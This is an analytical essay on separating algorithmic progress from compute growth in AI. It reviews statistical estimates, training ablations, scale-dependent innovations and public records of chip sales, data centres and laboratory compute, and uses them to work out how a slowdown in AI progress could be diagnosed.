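They estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Models in the same family should have about the same b, so differences in their capability reflect compute. Three families had enough data, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units of capability, or about eight months of progress at the frontier.

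With k fixed, b for each model is C − k log F. Among frontier models, excluding those distilled from larger ones, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by k and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6, which means the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year. Across the three families, the uncertainty ranged from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x.

Ho and colleagues tried several other approaches, with the following results.

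| Approach | Return to compute (k) | Rise in b (units a year) | Efficiency growth (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k from model families | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6x |
| k from all models together | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7x |
| Regression on compute and release date | about 0.12 (implied) | 0.37 | 20x |
| Comparing models of similar capability | not needed | not needed | 10x (median), from 2x to 400x |

Estimating k from all models together gives too large a value. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so k includes some of the algorithms' effect. Adding release date to the regression is meant to correct this, but compute and release date are so closely correlated that the regression can't reliably separate their effects.

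Comparing models of similar capability avoids k. The analyst picks a capability level and tracks the least compute needed to reach it, but the result depends heavily on the level. In the image data, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88% accuracy. Early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, so nearly all the improvement looks algorithmic. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, also tracks the least compute needed at each level. Its 60× estimate applies to followers matching an existing capability, which may be much easier than extending the frontier.

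### Diagnosing a hypothetical slowdown

The 2025 figures give a rough account of normal progress. Frontier capability rose 0.55 units a year. Subtracting the residual of 0.297 leaves 0.253 for compute, or 46% of the rise. Compute's contribution is k = 0.168 times the growth of log F, which implies that training compute grew e^(0.253/0.168) ≈ 4.5x a year.

The result fits other estimates of compute growth, but the way it was calculated almost guarantees this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about 4x a year for the largest training runs over the past decade, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 5x. Ho and colleagues obtained b by subtracting k log F from capability, so subtracting b from capability returns roughly the compute growth that went into the calculation, and would return it exactly if both trends covered the same models.

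Repeating the calculation for each family shows where the real uncertainty lies.

| Source of k | k | Residual | Left for compute | Share due to algorithms | Implied compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.168 | 0.297 | 0.253 | 54% | 4.5x |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 55% | 4.0x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 47% | 4.3x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 73% | 3.5x |

The implied compute growth barely changes, but the share due to algorithms ranges from just under half to almost three quarters. LLaMA 3.1 is the outlier, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. They trust its estimate less but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

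If frontier progress fell from 0.55 to 0.30 units a year, then with k at 0.168, the growth of effective compute would drop from about 26x a year to 6x. At least three explanations would fit this slowdown.

| Explanation | Compute growth | Contribution of compute | Residual | Efficiency growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute almost stops growing | 1.02x | 0.003 | 0.297 | 5.9x |
| Algorithms or data slow | 4.5x | 0.253 | 0.047 | 1.3x |
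| Both slow | 2x | 0.116 | 0.184 | 3.0x |

The training compute of the frontier models before and after the slowdown, including post-training, would decide between the three explanations. If last year's best model used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, this year's would have used about the same amount under the first explanation, 2.3 × 10²⁷ under the second and 10²⁷ under the third. These differences are large, but outside estimates of training compute can be poor. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of four, which is almost enough to confuse the first explanation with the second.

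If training compute kept growing, the analyst would next check experimental compute and inference spending per question, since slower growth in either could also lower the residual.

Even with perfect records, two analysts could draw opposite conclusions from the same scores and FLOP figures because k is uncertain. With the LLaMA 3.1 value of 0.12, the usual residual is 0.40 units a year, so progress would continue at that rate even if compute stopped growing. A fall in progress to 0.30 units a year would therefore have to involve algorithms or data, unless frontier models were using less compute than before. With the LLaMA 2 value of 0.20, a drop in compute growth from 4.3x to 1.2x a year would explain the whole slowdown.

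Epoch AI's latest trend of 14 points a year can't directly replace the older one in this calculation. It uses the rescaled index, so k would need a new value. It also covers a period dominated by reasoning models, whose training compute is harder to estimate.

### Compute and algorithms rise together

Laboratories have increased their compute and improved their methods over the same years, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In a regression with two explanatory variables, a correlation of r between them multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by 1/√(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.95, the standard errors are 3.2 times as large as they would be if the variables were uncorrelated. Adding more models from the same trend reduces these errors only slowly, because each new model tends to have both more compute and better algorithms.

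Using model families avoids this problem when estimating k, but it makes the whole calculation depend on twelve models from one company. Today's frontier models are larger and involve far more reinforcement learning, and nobody outside the laboratories knows whether their return to compute is similar. The residual is also imprecise. With k from the first LLaMA family, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly rise in b runs from 0.12 to 0.48 units. Halving a residual of 0.30 would change it by 0.15, which is less than the uncertainty in an average over several years, so the method could not reliably detect such a change within a single year.

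A compute slowdown would make it somewhat easier to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. If compute levelled off while researchers kept improving their methods, the two would no longer rise together, and the effect of algorithms alone would be clearer in later models. This advantage would shrink if algorithmic progress depends on compute, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests.

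### Differences between laboratories

The equations of 2022 and 2024 treat algorithmic quality as a function of the date, as if every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could seriously distort the results. Laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments, so unobserved differences in algorithmic quality may be correlated with those inputs.

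He demonstrates the problem with a simplified version of the 2024 equation that includes only data:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε

The regression leaves out ε, the part of the last term that represents a laboratory's hidden advantage over the average for that year. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes part of their advantage to data. The estimate of β is then too high, which makes the estimated rate of progress, b/β, too low. If they use less data, the estimated rate is too high.

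Companies with better algorithms could plausibly use either more data or less. A company with excellent engineers may be good at both algorithms and collecting data, but a company whose algorithms are already far ahead can release the best model without paying for a massive dataset.

Whitfill simulated the effect using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated only 16.5% a year when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, and Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures too seriously.

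He also compared estimates of β, which was about 0.37 in controlled experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and about 0.04 in the 2024 study. Dividing by a β that is nine times too small would overstate the rate of progress ninefold. If the same correction applied to compute as a whole, a halving time of eight months would become six years. Whitfill presents this as a first-pass estimate because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

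Good evidence supports his premise that laboratories differ. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses Shapley attribution to explain why some language models outperform others. Training compute accounts for 32% of the variation, lasting differences between companies for 14% to 34%, and progress shared by the whole industry for only 3% to 10%. These figures describe differences between models, so they do not show how much each factor contributed to growth at the frontier. Shared progress was still substantial over time. Matching the performance of late 2024 and early 2025 with the methods of roughly 19 months earlier would have taken 7.5 times as much compute, or about 3.5x a year.

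Anson Ho, lead author on both language-model papers, replies to Whitfill in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He concedes that the assumption of equal quality is clearly false and the criticism could be devastating for his 2024 estimate. He still thinks efficiency improves severalfold each year, because different approaches all allow for rapid progress and individual comparisons support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho puts the implied improvement at 2x to 5x a year.

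The comparison at equal compute is the better argument because it needs no estimate of β, though it covers only one case and one benchmark. Agreement between the statistical studies is less persuasive because they all rely on observational data, and the bias Whitfill describes could affect them all. *The Price of Progress* (2025) provides a more independent check. It takes the falling price of running models at a fixed level of performance, removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and finds that efficiency improves about 3x a year. But this is the efficiency of running models, which may not improve at the same rate as the efficiency of training them.

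Estimating k within families removes some of the bias, because every model in a family comes from the same laboratory. The estimate of b is still biased, since the leading model may come from a different laboratory each time. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and it performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating this as a month of algorithmic progress implies that efficiency grows by an absurd factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, a year. If the releases had come in the opposite order, the same calculation would have shown efficiency falling by four fifths in a month. A change in the leading laboratory can therefore look like an algorithmic slowdown even when no laboratory's methods have got worse.

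Whitfill suggests two remedies. Researchers can run experiments where they set the compute or the algorithm themselves, or look for events that changed a laboratory's compute without affecting the quality of its algorithms. A delay in connecting a data center to the grid might qualify, but only until the resulting shortage of compute for experiments began to affect the algorithms too.

### How errors in compute become false algorithmic slowdowns

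Any error in the compute estimate carries over into the residual. If an analyst overestimates a model's training compute by a factor of two, the calculated value of b is too low by k log 2, or 0.116 units. Suppose the previous year's estimate was correct and the true residual was 0.297. The analyst would measure only 0.181, and efficiency growth would appear to fall from 6x to 3x. The error in efficiency growth is also a factor of two because efficiency and compute must multiply to the same total.

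If every estimate is twice the true value, the errors cancel when the analyst compares one year with the next, so the growth rate is unaffected. Errors that change over time do distort it, and they are most likely to change during a slowdown. When laboratories stop publishing compute figures, for example, analysts may extend the old trend instead. Suppose a late data centre cuts compute growth from 4.5x to 2.25x while efficiency continues to grow at 6x. Capability then rises by about 0.43 units. An analyst who assumes that compute still grew 4.5x subtracts 0.253 for compute, gets a residual of 0.18 and concludes that algorithmic progress has halved, when the whole slowdown came from compute.

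The published figures have large gaps. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes data on training compute since 2024 as scarce and lists post-training compute among the data researchers most need. According to Ho, none of the pre-training estimates he reviews fully captures improvements in post-training, because too little is public about the compute involved.

Leaving out post-training compute can also produce a false slowdown later, when post-training stops growing. Suppose a laboratory spends 10 units of compute on pre-training every year and raises its post-training from 1 unit to 10. Its total compute grows from 11 to 20 units, or 1.8x, but an analyst who counts only pre-training sees no growth. If a unit of either kind is equally useful and true efficiency growth is 6x, the analyst measures 6 × 1.8 ≈ 11x. The next year, post-training stays at 10 units, and measured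 efficiency growth falls back to 6x. The analyst reports that algorithmic progress has nearly halved, although the only change is that the laboratory stopped expanding post-training.

Distillation causes a similar problem. A laboratory distils a model by training it on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher, but compute estimates usually count only the smaller model's training. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. This looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Training on synthetic data from a larger model has the same effect.

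Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate. Including them lowered estimated efficiency growth only slightly, from 6x a year to about 5x. However, laboratories often don't disclose which models they distilled, and Ho thinks that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 frontier model, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Distillation can't extend the frontier indefinitely, because it depends on having a more capable teacher. If a laboratory stopped training larger teachers for lack of compute, its later models would gain less from distillation, and the compute shortage would appear in the decomposition as slower algorithmic progress.

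## Training experiments that separate algorithms from compute

Statistical studies have to use the models that laboratories chose to train. In an experiment, the researchers train the models themselves and can change the algorithm while keeping compute and data the same. They can also test whether a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues couldn't check this, because their starting models did not span a wide enough range of training compute.

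An ablation removes one innovation from a modern training recipe, retrains the model and measures how much worse it gets. A scaling experiment repeats the comparison at several levels of compute. Both usually express the result as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an innovation cuts the compute needed for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, writes this gain as a function of compute, f(C), so the new algorithm needs only C/f(C) to match the old algorithm's performance at compute C. The function is constant for scale-independent innovations but changes with C for scale-dependent ones, so the gain measured for a scale-dependent innovation at one scale is wrong for other scales.

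### Single innovations and their combined effect

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) for every variant and compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Position of normalization, which keeps signals in a stable range | After each layer → before it | 1.87x |
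| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | SGD → AdamW | 1.67x |
| Encoding of word order | Sinusoidal → rotary | 1.44x |
| Activation function inside each layer | GeLU → SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm → RMSNorm | 1.09x |
| Learning-rate schedule | Older → newer schedules | Under 1.05x |

Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for switching from LSTMs (the earlier type of language network) to Transformers, predicts a combined gain of 21.7x, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 7.9x. They attribute the gap to the parts of a recipe being suited to one another. An old component does more damage in a modern model than it did in the model it was designed for, so testing one component at a time overstates what each contributed.

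The size of the shortfall depends on the method. When the researchers reverted four components of their modern Transformer to older forms, the separate estimates predicted a 3.55x difference. Curves fitted across several model sizes gave 1.33x, while individual training runs gave 2.7x. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found almost no shortfall for three innovations in a model of about 50 million parameters. Together they gave a 3.48x gain, compared with the 3.65x predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

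Gundlach and colleagues found that papers that introduce an innovation tend to report larger gains than later tests do. An analyst should therefore not judge algorithmic progress by adding up the gains reported for each innovation.

### Gains that grow with compute

The LSTM reads text one piece at a time, while the Transformer processes many pieces in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer, and fitted these curves:

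LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

L is the loss, C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute could remove. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger (0.093 versus 0.067). Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a given Transformer. That amount grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 ≈ 1.39, so the Transformer's advantage, the ratio of the two compute amounts, grows as its compute to the power 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies this advantage by about 2.4.

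The Transformer's advantage already grew within the range of the experiments, from 6.28x at a loss of 5.3 to 26x at a loss of 4.4 in an earlier version of the paper. By contrast, a Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so most later refinements save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale tested.

The benefit of changing how laboratories divide compute between model size and data also depended on scale. Guidance from OpenAI in 2020 led developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that developers should increase parameters and training text about equally. Using published equations rather than training new models, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this change gives a gain of about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.4x at 10²² FLOP.

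Extending these results to the largest models of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360x over LSTMs. The switch to Transformers contributes 352x and the rebalancing of data and parameters 3.7x, which leaves about 2.6x for everything else. Because these contributions multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and the rebalancing for 16%, or 88% together.

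These figures changed considerably between versions of the paper, though the share of the two scale-dependent changes hardly moved.

| Result | Earlier version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Combined gain in small models, predicted | 16.66x | 21.7x |
| Combined gain in small models, measured | 6.28x | 7.9x |
| Reconstructed gain up to 2023 | 6,930x | 3,360x |
| Share of the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

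### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The largest runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude less than the 2023 models to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents greatly change the total gain. When they varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Without that fixed point, it ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so this conclusion is much firmer than the total.

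Tuning is another source of error. Dropout is a standard technique for preventing overfitting, but removing it lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years finding the best way to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap between the two.

The experiments trained every model on the same collection of web text, so they provide no evidence about data quality. They also do not cover post-training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* predicts that reinforcement learning will be scale-dependent too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes. However, no published experiment shows how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

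The reconstruction probably understates scale dependence in one respect, because it assigns a constant 2x efficiency gain to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token (piece of text). Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that this gain grows with compute, exceeding 7x at 10²² FLOP for the best designs. In a direct test of the prediction, a model with 0.85 billion active parameters used less than a seventh of the compute to match a conventional 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same trillion tokens.

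### How slower compute growth lowers measured algorithmic progress

If an innovation saves more at larger scales, its measured benefit grows every time laboratories train a bigger model, even if nobody invents anything.

Suppose a laboratory raises its training compute 4x a year and its researchers find new scale-independent improvements worth 1.8x a year. An analyst measures its efficiency against LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows by 4^0.39 ≈ 1.7x a year, so the analyst measures algorithmic progress of about 3.1x. If compute growth falls to 2x, the Transformer's advantage grows by only 1.3x a year and measured progress drops to 2.4x, even though the researchers still find improvements worth 1.8x a year.

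Effective compute would grow 4.7x a year instead of 12.4x. Growth accounting would attribute about 72% of this slowdown to compute and 28% to algorithms, though slower compute growth caused all of it.

Algorithmic efficiency might have improved much more slowly without the growth in compute. Forethought uses figures from the earlier version of the MIT paper to compare the 21,400x gain between 2017 and 2025 with the 155x gain that the same innovations would have produced at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. The switch to Transformers accounts for almost all of the 155x gain.

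This effect would occur even if researchers had all the compute they wanted for experiments, so it would add to any slowdown caused by a shortage of experimental compute.

### The choice of reference algorithm

The analyst in the example could have avoided the mistake by measuring progress against a current Transformer instead of an LSTM. Total growth would then fall from 4 × 1.8 = 7.2x a year to 2 × 1.8 = 3.6x, and the whole drop would come from compute. Both calculations describe the same models, but the Transformer's better use of extra compute counts as algorithmic progress when the baseline is an LSTM and as part of the return to compute when the baseline is a Transformer.

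Gundlach and colleagues imagine a more extreme case, in which a laboratory trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year with ever more compute and no new ideas. Its algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, according to the paper's earlier version, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x.

A diagnosis should therefore use a recipe from just before the suspected slowdown as its reference. An ordinary Transformer may already be too old. If Tian and colleagues are right, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over it still grows with compute. The choice of reference also affects the statistical estimates. The 2024 study of language models covered the years before and after the switch to Transformers, so its rate probably includes some of the Transformer's growing advantage. The 2025 estimate should be less affected, because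 its return to compute comes from three families of Transformers.

### How much compute new ideas need

Because the benefit of a change can depend on scale, researchers may need large experiments to find important innovations. Sanderson and colleagues tested several changes in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They call a change compute-dependent if it helps little, or even hurts, in small models but helps in large ones. A gain below 1 means that the change wasted compute. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs when generating text, had a gain of 0.67x in the smaller model and 0.93x in the larger one. The gain from sparse attention, in which each piece of text attends to only some of the earlier ones, rose from 0.52x to 0.96x.

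These results are weak evidence for the distinction. Neither change became beneficial, and two model sizes so close together reveal little about frontier models. In the larger model, both changes also led to a lower final loss than the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with gains below 1 under the paper's definition. The combined gain from the three supposedly compute-independent innovations also fell from 3.5x to 1.8x in the larger model.

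In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, drew a stronger conclusion from an earlier version of the study. He argued that the largest advances historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and estimated that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong, where the piece was also posted, that researchers had originally found the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention with about 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, around seven orders of magnitude below the frontier runs of the time. The critic argued that the important question is whether researchers can use small experiments to predict large gains, not whether the gains are already large in small models.

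The critic is right about discovery, at least for the Transformer. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute behind 36 innovations in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by adding up the experiments in the original papers. The Transformer paper's experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation because they were more efficient ways to do the same mathematics. Some of these still required a lot of hardware, such as ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, which needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

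About half of the innovations Barnett counts would have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or if researchers had been limited to eight H100s. He concludes that compute limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, he counts every innovation equally, and half of the innovations may not have produced half of the gains.

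Compute requirements also grew 2.53x a year (95% confidence interval 1.86x to 3.38x) among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute. This could mean that good ideas have become harder to test, or only that researchers use whatever compute they have. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later validation at larger scales and innovations that laboratories keep secret, so they are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, although more economical researchers might have needed less.

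During a compute slowdown, researchers with modest hardware might therefore keep finding good ideas, while the benefits of existing scale-dependent innovations grow more slowly.

### Testing a live slowdown

If capability growth appeared to slow, a laboratory could look for the cause by retraining old and new recipes at matched compute. It would take at least three recipes: one from a year before the slowdown, one from when it began and one from a year later. It would train each on the same data at several compute budgets, tune each separately and test all the models in the same way. The first two recipes show the earlier rate of algorithmic progress, and the last two show the rate during the slowdown. With illustrative numbers, the results might look like this:

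| Gain in the year before | Gain in the year after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3x at every budget | 3x at every budget | Algorithms have not slowed, so the cause is probably compute, data or deployment |
| 3x at every budget | 1.5x at every budget | Algorithmic progress has slowed |
| 3x at every budget | 1.5x at small budgets, rising to 3x at large ones | The newer methods are scale-dependent, and the small runs understate their value at the frontier |

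Two recipes would give only the current rate, with nothing to compare it to. To include data in the diagnosis, the laboratory would also train each recipe on each year's dataset.

The closest public example is *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website. It combines yearly recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three runs per point on its main scaling curves. Most of the gain came from data. Better recipes alone gave 1.24x a year and better data alone gave 1.51x. Changing both gave 1.57x, less than the 1.87x expected if the two effects multiplied. A laboratory would therefore need to test the changes together as well as separately.

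Measuring a single year's change would require more precision than that study had. Its error bars for the yearly gain from recipes run from 1.19x to 1.29x, or an uncertainty of about 27% over six years. If each recipe had a similar, independent error, a fall from 3x to 1.7x a year would be only about one standard error. More runs would reduce the random error, but not the error from poor tuning, which the study describes as an additional source of uncertainty.

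A frontier laboratory could run a much larger test. Training three recipes at five compute budgets from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, with five model sizes at each budget and three runs of each size, would take about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 0.13% of a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though tuning would take additional compute. Post-training would need a separate comparison that starts from the same pre-trained model, at a scale large enough for reinforcement learning to work. Outsiders could test only published recipes, and progress on those may slow at a different time from progress inside the leading laboratories.

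## Records of compute, from chip sales to training runs

Compute is the best documented of the four components because a million chips and the buildings that house them are harder to hide than a training recipe. Evidence of them appears in company accounts, planning permits and satellite images. Records become scarcer further along the chain from investment to finished model. Chipmakers report sales every quarter, but outsiders may never learn how much computation went into a particular model.

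| Link | Main public evidence | Typical delay | Sign of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Quarterly accounts of cloud companies | Weeks after each quarter | Slower growth, or lower spending plans |
| Chip sales | Chipmakers' accounts, analysts' estimates, customs records | One to three months | Less growth in computing power sold, across several makers |
| Data centres and power | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Opening dates uncertain by about three months | Late openings, or chips waiting for power |
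| One laboratory's compute | Disclosed power capacity, reported cloud bills | Two months to most of a year | Slower growth, after allowing for prices |
| Split between research and serving | Stock-market filings, leaked accounts | Several months to more than a year | A falling share for research |
| Final training run | Technical reports, outside estimates | At release, or never | Successive models with similar training compute |

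### Capital spending and chip sales

Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, lead the construction of AI data centres. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected AI spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, including maintenance of existing systems and future capacity such as leases and power contracts. Capital spending is therefore an early sign of compute growth but a poor measure of the compute available now.

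Spending and computing power also grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), hyperscaler spending has grown about 70% a year and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which suggests that computing capacity has grown 2x to 3x a year. If chips stopped becoming more cost-effective, computing capacity would grow more slowly even if spending kept growing at the same rate.

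Chip sales are a more direct measure. Chipmakers often don't publish exact figures, so Epoch AI combines financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). It converts each type of chip into H100 equivalents by comparing its peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025.

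Growth in quarterly sales fell from roughly 6x in 2023 to about 2.5x a year, and it may have slowed further since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recently started shipping its Rubin chips but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. A slowdown at one chipmaker is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown across all chipmakers.

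Growth estimates also depend on the period chosen. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a January summary of Epoch AI's data, gives growth of 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.7x to 4.1x. Unlike the period for the later 2.5x estimate, this one includes the surge of 2023, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that growth slowed during 2026.

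Laboratories use the whole stock of working chips, which responds slowly to a change in sales. If yearly sales are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units, sales growth drops from 6x to 2.5x, while growth in the cumulative total (1, 7, 22 and 59.5 units) falls from 7x to 3.1x and then 2.7x. In the second year of slower sales growth, the stock is still growing a little faster than sales.

Peak speed is also an incomplete measure of what chips can do. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x, because running agents also depends on memory and communication between chips.

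### Data centres and power

Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of individual sites by multiplying their estimated peak power by the energy efficiency of the chips that each company mostly buys. Its dataset covers only 26% of world computing capacity but concentrates on the largest sites. For record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, and its estimated opening dates to be within three months.

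The seven-month doubling time of the largest site, or 3.3x a year, comes from only ten records. When Epoch AI added random errors of the expected size and refitted the trend 1,000 times, the middle 90% of results ran from 2.3x to 5.1x. The 2.5x growth in chip sales falls inside this range, so the largest site may not be growing faster than sales.

The expected gap after Colossus 2 will soon be a good example of a false alarm. Epoch AI projected that the site would reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026 and that the next record, in October 2027, would be 2 million. The trend line reaches about 4 million by then. Extending Epoch AI's prediction interval suggests that the record will fall below that interval around the end of 2026, so a statistical test would indicate a slowdown. Yet the sites in Iowa and Louisiana that should bring the record back towards the trend are due within months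 of October 2027.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5x a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6x a year. Power needs doubled every year, so performance per watt improved by only about 1.3x a year. If the power available to the largest systems stopped growing, their performance would therefore grow by about 1.3x a year instead of 2.5x, unless chip efficiency improved faster.

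### What each laboratory has

OpenAI is the easiest laboratory to track because it disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled Nvidia's sales, after a short delay for installation. The estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

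A second method divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices and gives almost the same answer, 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, however, the first method gives 384,000 and the second 506,000, so OpenAI's compute grew 4.5x in 2025 by the first method and 3.2x by the second. Two estimates can be close on the level of compute and still differ on whether growth has slowed. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it requires fewer assumptions.

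The evidence for other laboratories is weaker. The best figure for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.4 gigawatts, from a memo that its competitor OpenAI wrote for investors. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have expanded late in the year or used cheaper chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind could have 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, depending on how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses.

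Spending figures can be available sooner. In mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. On average, this spending has grown 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, but growth can vary widely from year to year. Anthropic's reported spending grew 5.8x from 2023 to 2024, from $433 million to $2.5 billion, and then 2.7x in 2025, to $6.8 billion. An analyst at the end of 2025 would have seen a sharp slowdown in growth, but by the third quarter of 2026 spending was almost six times the 2025 rate. The yearly figures come from different reports and may not cover exactly the same costs.

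Rising prices account for some of the latest increase in spending. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in 2026, and Anthropic may be paying a large premium to rent SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. If a laboratory triples its spending while prices rise 30%, its compute grows only 2.3x.

These laboratories can outgrow world chip supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. A slowdown in world chip production could therefore take years to affect these laboratories, and their growth could then fall sharply once they had little share left to gain.

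### From a laboratory's total to the final run

A breakdown of a laboratory's spending can help show how it divides its chips between research, training and customers, but Epoch AI found enough information for one at only three companies: Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, but MiniMax's figures ended in September 2025 and Z.ai's in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could disclose similar figures if they go public.

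How a laboratory divides its compute can matter as much as the total. If its compute grows 4x in a year while the share used to serve customers rises from 40% to 70%, compute for research and training grows only 2x. The final training run can shrink even when research compute grows, as happened with GPT-5.

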